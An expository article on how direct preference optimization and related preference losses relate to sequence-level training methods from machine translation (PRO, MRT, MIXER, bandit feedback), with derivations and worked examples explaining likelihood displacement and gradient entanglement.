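# Failures of direct preference optimization compared with sequence-level training in machine translation

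## How translation systems and language models are trained on whole outputs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a human or an automatic judge has marked one response as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Training raises the model's probability for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers apply DPO and its many variants late in training, to models that already write fluently. They use these methods instead of reinforcement learning because they are simpler and take less compute.

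DPO training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but the chosen response often becomes less probable in absolute terms. The loss still improves because the probability of the rejected response falls faster, and the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, still report the effect for DPO and for SimPO, a popular variant.

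In the early 2000s, translation researchers began training systems on scores and rankings of whole sentences. This is called sequence-level training, in contrast to training on each next word separately. Researchers also documented its failures. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) traced overly short translations largely to the score that the tuning method optimized. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) showed that reinforcement learning concentrated probability on words that were already likely. Both papers predate DPO, so if one of these failures resembles one of DPO's, a shared cause is only a hypothesis and needs separate evidence.

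### From next-token probabilities to whole sequences

Language models and neural translation systems write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

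$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $|y|$ for the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36. Most papers use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum.

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. At 200 tokens, with the same probability per token, it is below one in a billion. Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others.

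Developers usually train such a model with likelihood training, which adjusts $\theta$ to raise the summed log-probability of the tokens in a human-written text. In translation, that text is a reference translation. For chat models, it is usually a demonstration of a good answer, and developers call the step supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The loss at each position is the negative log-probability of the correct next token, given the correct tokens before it.

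### Why likelihood was not enough for translation

Translations are not judged by their likelihood, and this was already a recognized problem for the statistical systems of the early 2000s. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) wrote that likelihood has "only a loose relation to the final translation quality" and instead tuned a system directly on an automatic evaluation score.

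Another criticism of likelihood training, which arose with neural systems, is that the model learns to predict each word from the correct preceding words but in use predicts from words it generated itself. One early error can therefore put it in a context unlike anything in its training data, where further errors become more likely. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

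The evaluation score in nearly all of this work is BLEU. It counts runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words (n-grams) in the system's translation and asks what fraction of each, $p_n$, also occurs in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{4} p_n\Big)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

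where $c$ is the length of the system's output and $r$ that of the reference. Suppose the reference is "the committee will vote on the new budget next Tuesday", ten words long.

| Candidate translation | Mean precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will vote | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| the committee will vote on the new budget | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| the committee will vote on the new budget next Monday | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
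| the new budget goes to a committee vote next Tuesday | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the four-word fragment would get a perfect score. The penalty applies only to translations that are too short; overlong ones lose points only through lower precision. The example also shows how crude the score is. A translation with the wrong day scores higher than one that leaves the day out, and a tolerable paraphrase scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Standard BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, where a zero is rare. Methods that need a score for each sentence use a smoothed version, BLEU+1.

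### Systems that learn from a score

A phrase-based system, the usual design before neural networks, stores a large table of phrase pairs from existing translations and assembles new sentences from them. It chooses among candidate translations by computing numbers, called features, for each one, such as how often its phrases translate each other, how fluent it is under a separate language model, and how many words it has. Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, supplied the framework for treating every source of knowledge as a feature. A candidate's score is the weighted sum of its features, and "tuning" means finding the weights. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, give a toy example with two features and weights of −2 and 1. For the French "il ne va pas", the candidate "he does not go" has features (3,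 8) and scores 2, while "she not go" has features (6, 1) and scores −11. Their real phrase-based systems had 15 features in the basic version and up to 6,333 in the extended one. According to Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, developers traditionally tuned the weights on about a thousand sentences that were not used to build the phrase table, because the table can store long phrases from its own data, and tuning on that data would produce weights that favour them.

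A neural translation model replaces the phrase table and hand-made features with one network, which reads the source sentence and writes the translation token by token. It uses the product formula above, with the source sentence in place of the prompt. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained such a model for Chinese to English by likelihood on 2.56 million sentence pairs, and then continued training it on BLEU. The change from phrase-based to neural models matters for a comparison with DPO because every update to a neural model changes a probability distribution over all possible outputs, so probability can move to sentences that no one scored. Tuning a phrase-based system adjusts a handful of weights, or at most some thousands, and only the order of the candidates counts.

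BLEU gives a neural model no gradient to follow: it is computed on finished words, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the words as they were. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, gets round this by sampling. The model writes a translation, the translation earns a reward $r$ (its BLEU score, say), and the update treats the sampled words as if they had been the correct ones, scaled by how good the result was. In Ranzato and colleagues' version the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores $o_t$ that go into the softmax at step $t$ is

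$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} = (r - \bar r_t)\,\big(p_t - \mathbf{1}(w_t)\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over next words and $\mathbf{1}(w_t)$ is a vector with a one at the sampled word and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand bracket is the gradient of ordinary likelihood training. The left-hand one holds the baseline $\bar r_t$, an estimate of the reward to expect at that point. If the translation does better than the baseline, its words become more probable; if it does worse, they become less probable. A baseline makes the updates less noisy, and as Choshen and colleagues note, shifting all rewards by a constant does not change which parameters are best.

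REINFORCE made no progress on these tasks when the model started from random weights. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with likelihood training and gradually switched to REINFORCE, first for the last two or three words of each sentence and then for more, a procedure they named MIXER. On German–English subtitles of TED talks, likelihood training reached a BLEU score of 17.74 out of 100 and MIXER reached 20.73. A rival method that kept the word-by-word loss but fed the model some of its own predictions reached 20.12, so most of the improvement on this task may have come from reducing exposure bias rather than from training on the evaluation score. Summarization was scored with ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in two-word runs. There, feeding in predictions lowered the score slightly, from 13.01 to 12.18, while MIXER raised it to 16.22.

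### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO comes out of reinforcement learning too, although the finished method contains none. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people prefer the chosen response $y_w$ to the rejected response $y_l$ with probability

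$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF fits a separate reward model to the preference data in this way and then trains the language model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model taken before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

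This maximization has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the expected value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$, so the objective for one prompt rearranges to

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible response, and it makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. It does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

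As a training method this is no use yet, since summing over every possible response is hopelessly expensive. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

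$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ is the increase in the log-probability of response $y$ since this training began. The implicit reward of $y$ is $\beta\, s_\theta(y)$, so the language model also serves as its own reward model. The loss depends only on the margin, which is the difference inside $\sigma$.

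This makes the opening puzzle possible. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 30. The margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less probable. The loss would have been the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had risen by 10 and that of the rejected response had fallen by 10.

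Rafailov and colleagues analysed the gradient and described its two terms as increasing the likelihood of $y_w$ and decreasing that of $y_l$. Each description is correct for its own term, but both terms act on the same parameters, so their sum is not guaranteed to raise the likelihood of $y_w$. Rafailov and colleagues did warn that the model could degenerate without the gradient's weight, which shrinks as the model learns to rank a pair correctly. Im and colleagues attributed displacement to the cancellation of $Z(x)$, which leaves the loss with no term to hold the overall level of the two probabilities in place. The equivalence with RLHF still holds, but only at the optimum. Training uses only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt and stops well short of any optimum.

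### SimPO

Direct preference objectives, the family to which DPO belongs, all raise a model's score for the chosen response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. They differ in what they use as the score. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO's score is not the quantity that guides generation: a model can have the larger implicit reward on the chosen response and still be likelier to write the rejected one. In their experiments with DPO, only about half of the training pairs ended up with the chosen response ahead in average log-probability per token. Their loss uses that average directly:

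$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

SimPO divides an output's log-probability by its length, whereas DPO sums over all tokens, and SimPO has no reference model. It also adds a target margin $\gamma$ between the preferred and rejected outputs, which Meng and colleagues set between 0.5 and 1.5. Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, but it also removes the only term that tied the model to its starting point. Meng and colleagues report that a small learning rate and varied data kept the drift low in their runs, but the loss itself does not guarantee this. Like DPO's loss, SimPO's rewards a difference between the two outputs, so the average log-probabilities of both can fall while the difference grows.

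### Where the pairs come from

REINFORCE learns from on-policy data, meaning outputs that the current model has just produced. Outputs from another source, or from an earlier version of the model, are off-policy. In the DPO recipe, the reference model generates two responses per prompt, people compare them, and training runs on this fixed set of pairs. The pairs start on-policy and become off-policy as the model changes. Often they are off-policy from the beginning, because developers prefer to reuse public preference datasets whose responses came from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model to maximize the likelihood of the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the data.

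Researchers use the term "on-policy" loosely. Razin and colleagues call pairs on-policy if the model generated both candidates before training. Meng and colleagues had the starting model generate five responses to each prompt, then used an automatic scorer to pick the best and the worst. They did this once, and more cautiously described the setup as closer to on-policy.

### The failures, and a short chronology

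Likelihood displacement occurs when a training run lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Generation collapse occurs when one or a few tokens dominate everything the model writes, making its text repetitive. Length bias is a systematic drift toward outputs that are too long or too short for the task.

The methods behind these failures, and behind their counterparts in translation, arrived in this order:

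- **2003.** Och introduces minimum error rate training (MERT) for feature weights. It works out how the evaluation score changes as each weight moves, over a given set of candidate translations, and picks the best values, as Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe it.
- **2011.** Hopkins and May publish pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), which learns the weights from pairs of candidates, one better than the other, and copes with thousands of features where MERT manages a couple of dozen.
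- **2015–2016.** Sequence-level training reaches neural models. MIXER appears in November 2015, and a month later Shen and colleagues follow with minimum risk training (MRT), which maximizes the expected score over a small sample of candidates.
- **2023.** Rafailov and colleagues publish DPO, with experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue.
- **2024.** Preference losses come back to translation with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Haoran Xu and colleagues designed for that task. In the form that Meng and colleagues give, its loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. That is DPO without the reference model, plus plain likelihood training on the chosen translation.

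## What translation's ranking and risk objectives share with DPO

PRO tunes a phrase-based system by ranking candidate translations, and MRT trains a neural one by moving probability from worse candidates to better ones. Both compare outputs for the same source sentence, as DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. For a single pair, the three objectives are almost the same formula. This similarity is the main reason to expect translation's failures and fixes to help us understand DPO, though it explains less than one might hope.

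### PRO: ranking as classification

A phrase-based system scores a candidate $y$ as $h(y) = w \cdot f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the candidate's feature vector and $w$ the weights. Hopkins and May wanted weights that rank candidates in the same order as BLEU+1. Candidate $a$ outscores candidate $b$ exactly when $w \cdot (f(a) - f(b))$ is positive, so any standard linear classifier can learn the ranking by classifying difference vectors as positive or negative. In their toy example, subtracting the features of "she not go" from those of the better "he does not go" gives (−3, 7), a positive training example, and the reverse subtraction gives (3, −7), a negative one.

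A full run repeats this loop up to 30 times:

1. The system translates each tuning sentence with its current weights and saves the best candidates, 1,500 in these experiments. They join the candidates from earlier rounds.
2. PRO draws 5,000 random pairs per sentence from the accumulated list.
3. It rejects pairs whose BLEU+1 scores differ by less than 0.05 and keeps the 50 with the widest gaps, since the aim is to separate good translations from bad ones and not to settle close calls.
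4. A classifier learns new weights from the difference vectors of the surviving pairs.
5. The system moves its weights one tenth of the way toward the new ones.

Hopkins and May mainly used logistic regression as the classifier. For each pair, it minimizes $-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$. Replacing $h(y)$ with DPO's implicit reward $\beta\, s_\theta(y)$ gives the DPO loss.

They got similar results with a support vector machine, so the choice of loss seems to have mattered little. Dreyer and Dong (2015), in *APRO*, later dropped the sampling and used every pair in the list, with the loss $\max\big(0,\, 1 - h(y_w) + h(y_l)\big)^2$. This loss is zero once the better candidate scores at least 1 higher, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches zero, as Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) point out for DPO in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*.

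In a synthetic tuning test, PRO recovered up to 1,000 hidden weights almost perfectly, while MERT got steadily worse as the number of weights grew. On real data, PRO roughly matched or beat the other methods in all 12 combinations of system, language pair and feature set. Its BLEU score also varied less over five repeated runs on Urdu–English, with a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.13 for MERT.

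### MRT: expected score over a sample

MRT works with probabilities instead of feature weights. For a source sentence $x$, the model samples a set $S$ of candidate translations, and training maximizes their average reward:

$$\tilde R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Shen and colleagues write this as a loss to minimize, which only reverses the sign. The reward $r(y)$ is usually smoothed sentence-level BLEU. $Q$ is the model's distribution restricted to the sample and rescaled to sum to one. In their example, three candidates have rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an average reward of 0.50, and one that gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 has an average of 0.83.

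The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the model's probabilities affect each candidate's weight. Shen and colleagues settled on 0.005, with 100 samples per sentence. At that setting, a candidate a thousand times likelier than another gets only about 3.5% more weight. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 hurt BLEU badly, and lowering it to 0.0001 hurt it less severely. With the right value, MRT improved on likelihood training by up to 7.2 BLEU points in Chinese–English. Two human evaluators compared translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred MRT's in just over half the cases and the likelihood model's in just under a quarter.

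Choshen and colleagues derive the gradient. For a sample of distinct candidates, their expression rearranges to

$$\nabla_\theta \tilde R = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \bar r = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(y)$$

Each update pushes up the probability of candidates with above-average rewards and pushes down the rest. The average $\bar r$ serves as the baseline does in REINFORCE, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) also note in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The coefficients $Q(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$ sum to zero, so the upward and downward pushes balance within the sample. In REINFORCE, by contrast, a sampled translation can take probability from any other output.

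### MRT with two candidates

The next step is a fresh derivation and not a result from the literature, but it needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the sample holds two candidates, the chosen one with reward 1 and the rejected one with reward 0. The average reward is then just $Q(y_w)$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{P(y_w)^\alpha}{P(y_w)^\alpha + P(y_l)^\alpha} = \frac{1}{1 + \big(P(y_l)/P(y_w)\big)^\alpha} = \sigma\big(\alpha \log P(y_w) - \alpha \log P(y_l)\big)$$

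For comparison, the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log P(y_w) - \beta \log P(y_l) - \beta\, c_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad c_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

DPO differs from MRT's two-candidate objective only in its outer logarithm and a constant offset from the reference model, and its $\beta$ corresponds to MRT's $\alpha$. CPO, the preference method designed for translation, has no reference model, so its preference term is exactly the negative logarithm of the MRT objective.

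The logarithm doesn't change which model is best on a single pair, but it changes how much each pair counts in a large dataset. With $q = Q(y_w)$, both gradients point along $\nabla \log P(y_w) - \nabla \log P(y_l)$. MRT multiplies this direction by $\alpha\, q(1-q)$, and CPO's preference term multiplies it by $\beta(1-q)$. If the model strongly favours $y_l$, with $q = 0.01$, the factors are about $0.01\alpha$ and $0.99\beta$. MRT hardly updates on such a pair, while the logarithmic loss gives it nearly the largest update possible. A good model often assigns a low $q$ to mislabelled pairs, so bad labels should affect the two objectives differently even though both rank outputs by the same quantity.

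### A common shift changes nothing

Multiplying the probabilities of both candidates by the same number leaves the MRT, DPO and PRO objectives unchanged. In MRT, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In DPO, both log-probabilities shift by the same amount, so the margin does not change. PRO also depends only on the difference between two scores.

Suppose the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.20. The table compares two possible outcomes of training. DPO's reference model is the starting model, and the PRO row uses log-probabilities as scores.

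| | Start | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen response | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the rejected response | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Probability of all other responses | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| MRT objective, α = 1 (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| PRO's logistic loss (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| DPO loss, β = 1 (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

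Ending A is a small example of likelihood displacement. The chosen response loses half its probability, and 0.33 of probability moves to responses outside the pair. Yet each objective improves exactly as much as in ending B, where the chosen response gains probability. The true expected reward differs between the two endings. If every other response has a reward of 0, the expected reward equals the probability of the chosen response, which falls to 0.15 in ending A and rises to 0.53 in ending B.

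MRT can also fail to maximize expected reward in less extreme cases. Choshen and colleagues constructed a model with three possible outputs and one parameter, in which expected reward peaks when the parameter is 0.25. MRT with a sample size of two instead settles at about 0.295 from almost any starting point. They concluded that MRT often works, but that there is no theoretical basis for saying it maximizes expected reward.

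Rafailov and colleagues discuss the same invariance in terms of rewards. Adding any function of the prompt to a reward leaves every preference probability unchanged, which they call a well-known under-specification of such models. They show that this does not harm their theory, because rewards that differ only by such a function lead to the same optimal policy. However, this argument applies only at the optimum, which DPO training does not reach in practice.

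### Learning from users' preferences, 2016–2018

The closest precursor of DPO came from a group in Heidelberg that wanted translation systems to learn from their users. Users can judge a translation far more easily than they can write a correct one. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, simulated such a user for phrase-based systems. The learner produced one translation and received one score, computed from a hidden reference translation. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because the learner receives a score only for the translation it chose.

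Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the idea to neural models and included a version that learns from pairs. The model produces two translations of a sentence, a simulated user compares them, and the update uses the comparison directly, with no reward model in between. In that respect it was a direct preference method six years before DPO. The objective is the expected loss over pairs that the current model samples,

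$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\langle y_i, y_j\rangle \sim p_\theta}\big[\Delta(\langle y_i, y_j\rangle)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is either the difference in quality or simply 0 or 1. Finding a suitable worse translation took some care. Negating the network's scores before the softmax makes unlikely words likely, but sampling every word that way gave text that was neither fluent nor related to the source. They therefore used the negated scores at one random position and sampled the remaining words normally, so the second translation was a slightly damaged one.

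Pairwise training gained less than training on a numerical score for a single translation when Kreutzer and colleagues adapted a French–English model from parliamentary debates to news commentary and to TED talks. Pairwise training gained up to 1.79 BLEU points on news and nothing significant on TED. Training on a numerical score gained up to 2.89 points on news and 5.18 on TED, and up to 4.08 and 5.89 with a baseline subtracted from the reward. Pairwise training did finish much sooner, usually within tens of thousands of examples rather than hundreds of thousands. The feedback was simulated and free of noise, so human error cannot explain the weak result, but the unusual way of sampling worse translations might.

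In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had university students judge 800 German–English translations, either on a five-point scale or as 400 pairs. The raters agreed about equally on both, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.24 for pairs and 0.23 for ratings. Adjusting the ratings for each rater's strictness raised their alpha to 0.28. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves on pairs, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant.

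The 2018 paper then compared three ways to use the judgments, starting from a model with a BLEU score of 27.0:

- A reward model trained on the ratings, followed by reinforcement learning, reached 28.1.
- A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the pairs, followed by the same reinforcement learning, reached 27.8. This is the RLHF recipe that DPO later simplified.
- Training directly on the fixed log of rated translations, with no new samples, reached 27.5.

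The fixed log is the variant most like DPO's usual data. For each logged translation, its objective multiplies the reward by the model's probability for that translation, divided by the sum of the probabilities of all translations in the current training batch. This gives it the familiar property that scaling all these probabilities down by the same factor does not change its value. But the small gain does not show that this invariance caused any harm. Kreutzer and colleagues blamed overfitting to a tiny dataset, and clean simulated rewards for the same translations gave the same 27.5.

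### The argument from translation

With these methods in view, the case for learning from translation's history can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. PRO, MRT and DPO have objectives of the same form.
2. The failures follow from that form.
3. Translation's repairs act on that form.
4. So the repairs should also work for DPO.

The algebra supports the claim about form, at least for one pair. In practice, MRT compares 100 candidates with graded rewards and an $\alpha$ of 0.005, rather than two candidates marked right and wrong. PRO only has to order candidates, whereas DPO changes a distribution over all possible responses. PRO's scores are also linear in at most a few thousand weights, so with a logistic loss, training on a given set of pairs has no local optima worse than the global one. DPO has no such guarantee because it trains a network with billions of parameters (up to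 six billion in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments), whose scores are not linear in its weights.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from the objective's form to the failure, because the invariance permits ending A but doesn't cause it. If every possible response had its own freely adjustable score before the softmax, DPO's gradient on a single pair would raise the chosen score, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave all others unchanged. The chosen response could then only become more probable, and training from the starting point in the table would lead to ending B. Displacement must therefore have another cause. The obvious candidate is that responses in a real model share parameters, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of others.

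Phrase-based systems share parameters too, so widening the margin between two translations can push a worse one to the top, as Hopkins and May's toy example shows. Changing the first weight from −2 to −5 lowers the score of "he does not go" from 2 to −7 and that of "she not go" from −11 to −29. The margin grows from 13 to 22, which would be an improvement if training used only this pair. But a third candidate, the inferior "he goes not" with features (2, 4), falls only from 0 to −6 and now ranks first. In PRO, the system translates the sentence again, "he goes not" comes out on top and joins the candidate list, and new pairs containing it correct the weights. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a response that rises in this way never enters the data.

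Experiments with PRO also suggest that results depend on more than the loss. Dreyer and Dong kept the loss fixed on English–Swedish and tried eight settings for sampling the training pairs, each at three settings for how far the weights moved in each round. Most runs scored between about 20.5 and 23 BLEU, but one collapsed to 7.9. Two years earlier, Nakov and colleagues had traced similar collapses in PRO to extremely bad negative examples.

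That also bears on the third premise, because a repair such as refreshing the candidates changes the data but not the formula. Other repairs depend on reference translations, which have no equivalent in open-ended conversation. A reference is a correct answer from a professional, so raising its probability is nearly always sensible, whereas a chosen response in a chat dataset is only the better of two and may be poor. Even in translation, the value of references is disputed. Shen and colleagues put the reference in every MRT sample. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) left it out, and Choshen and colleagues relay a warning that including it can destabilize training by pulling the model toward text very unlike its own.

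Berger and colleagues tested a preference loss without a separate term to make good translations more likely. They trained an English–German and an English–Russian model on pairs in which the chosen translation was a human editor's correction of the rejected one. They used identity preference optimization (IPO), which targets a fixed margin between the two translations instead of an ever larger one. They argue that such losses re-rank outputs, so two unlikely translations can swap places and both stay unlikely. The German model could already translate, and IPO alone brought it to 97.2 on an automatic quality score, close to the 97.0 from likelihood training on the corrections. The Russian model often translated its instructions instead of the source text. IPO raised its score from 65.1 to only 72.9, while likelihood training raised it to 93.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IPO, since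 editors had left more than half of the Russian translations unchanged and those pairs contain no preference. Still, the result fits the idea that a ranking loss needs a model whose good outputs are already likely.

The last difference is the source of the judgments. BLEU+1 can score any new candidate immediately and for free if a reference exists, so PRO can refresh its pairs 30 times. People cannot do the same, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer consider MRT less attractive for human feedback because it needs several judgments per sentence. Human labels are also noisy. Before the rating study, Kreutzer and others had tried and failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of an online shop had left on product titles. They blamed unreliable users, because simulated ratings had worked on the same kind of text. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence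 Tasks* (2020) criticized work on summarization and language models for adopting pairwise preferences without checking how reliable they were.

This gap has narrowed because many developers now use a model to pick the chosen and rejected responses. An early example in translation, *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023), slightly predates CPO and needed neither human judges nor references. It rated each sampled translation by how well it agreed with the other samples, then used DPO to train the model toward those ratings. A developer could use an automatic judge like this to refresh DPO's pairs as PRO does, but the model would also learn the judge's mistakes.

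## Why the probability of preferred responses falls

Most of the evidence supports the suspicion that chosen responses lose probability because they share parameters with the rejected ones.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the average likelihood of the chosen responses across the whole dataset, so some chosen responses can become more likely even when displacement occurs. Razin and colleagues also apply the test to single pairs. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The chosen response's own probability isn't enough to tell which kind has occurred, because that depends on which responses gained the probability it lost.

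### One update changes both responses

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a single training step on one pair does to each response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the changes are approximately

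$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, on $\beta$ and on how badly the model currently ranks the pair. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. It appears in both formulas, so neither response can change independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

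The chosen response loses probability when the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response gains probability when it exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$. Both cannot happen in the same step, because the margin changes by about $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. Here is a made-up example with two parameters, $C = 1$ and a chosen gradient of (2, 0), whose squared length is 4:

| Rejected gradient | Inner product | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability |
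|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 | +2 | −8 |
| (3, 1) | 6 | −2 | −4 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | +2 | +0.75 |

With a rejected gradient of (3, 1), the probabilities of both responses fall, which is likelihood displacement. With (1, 0.5), both probabilities rise, which is also a problem if the rejected response is harmful.

Overlap lowers the probability of the chosen response only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$, since the inner product cannot otherwise exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues often found that $g_l$ was longer. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, both responses became less probable. Under SimPO, the average log-probability per token also fell for both.

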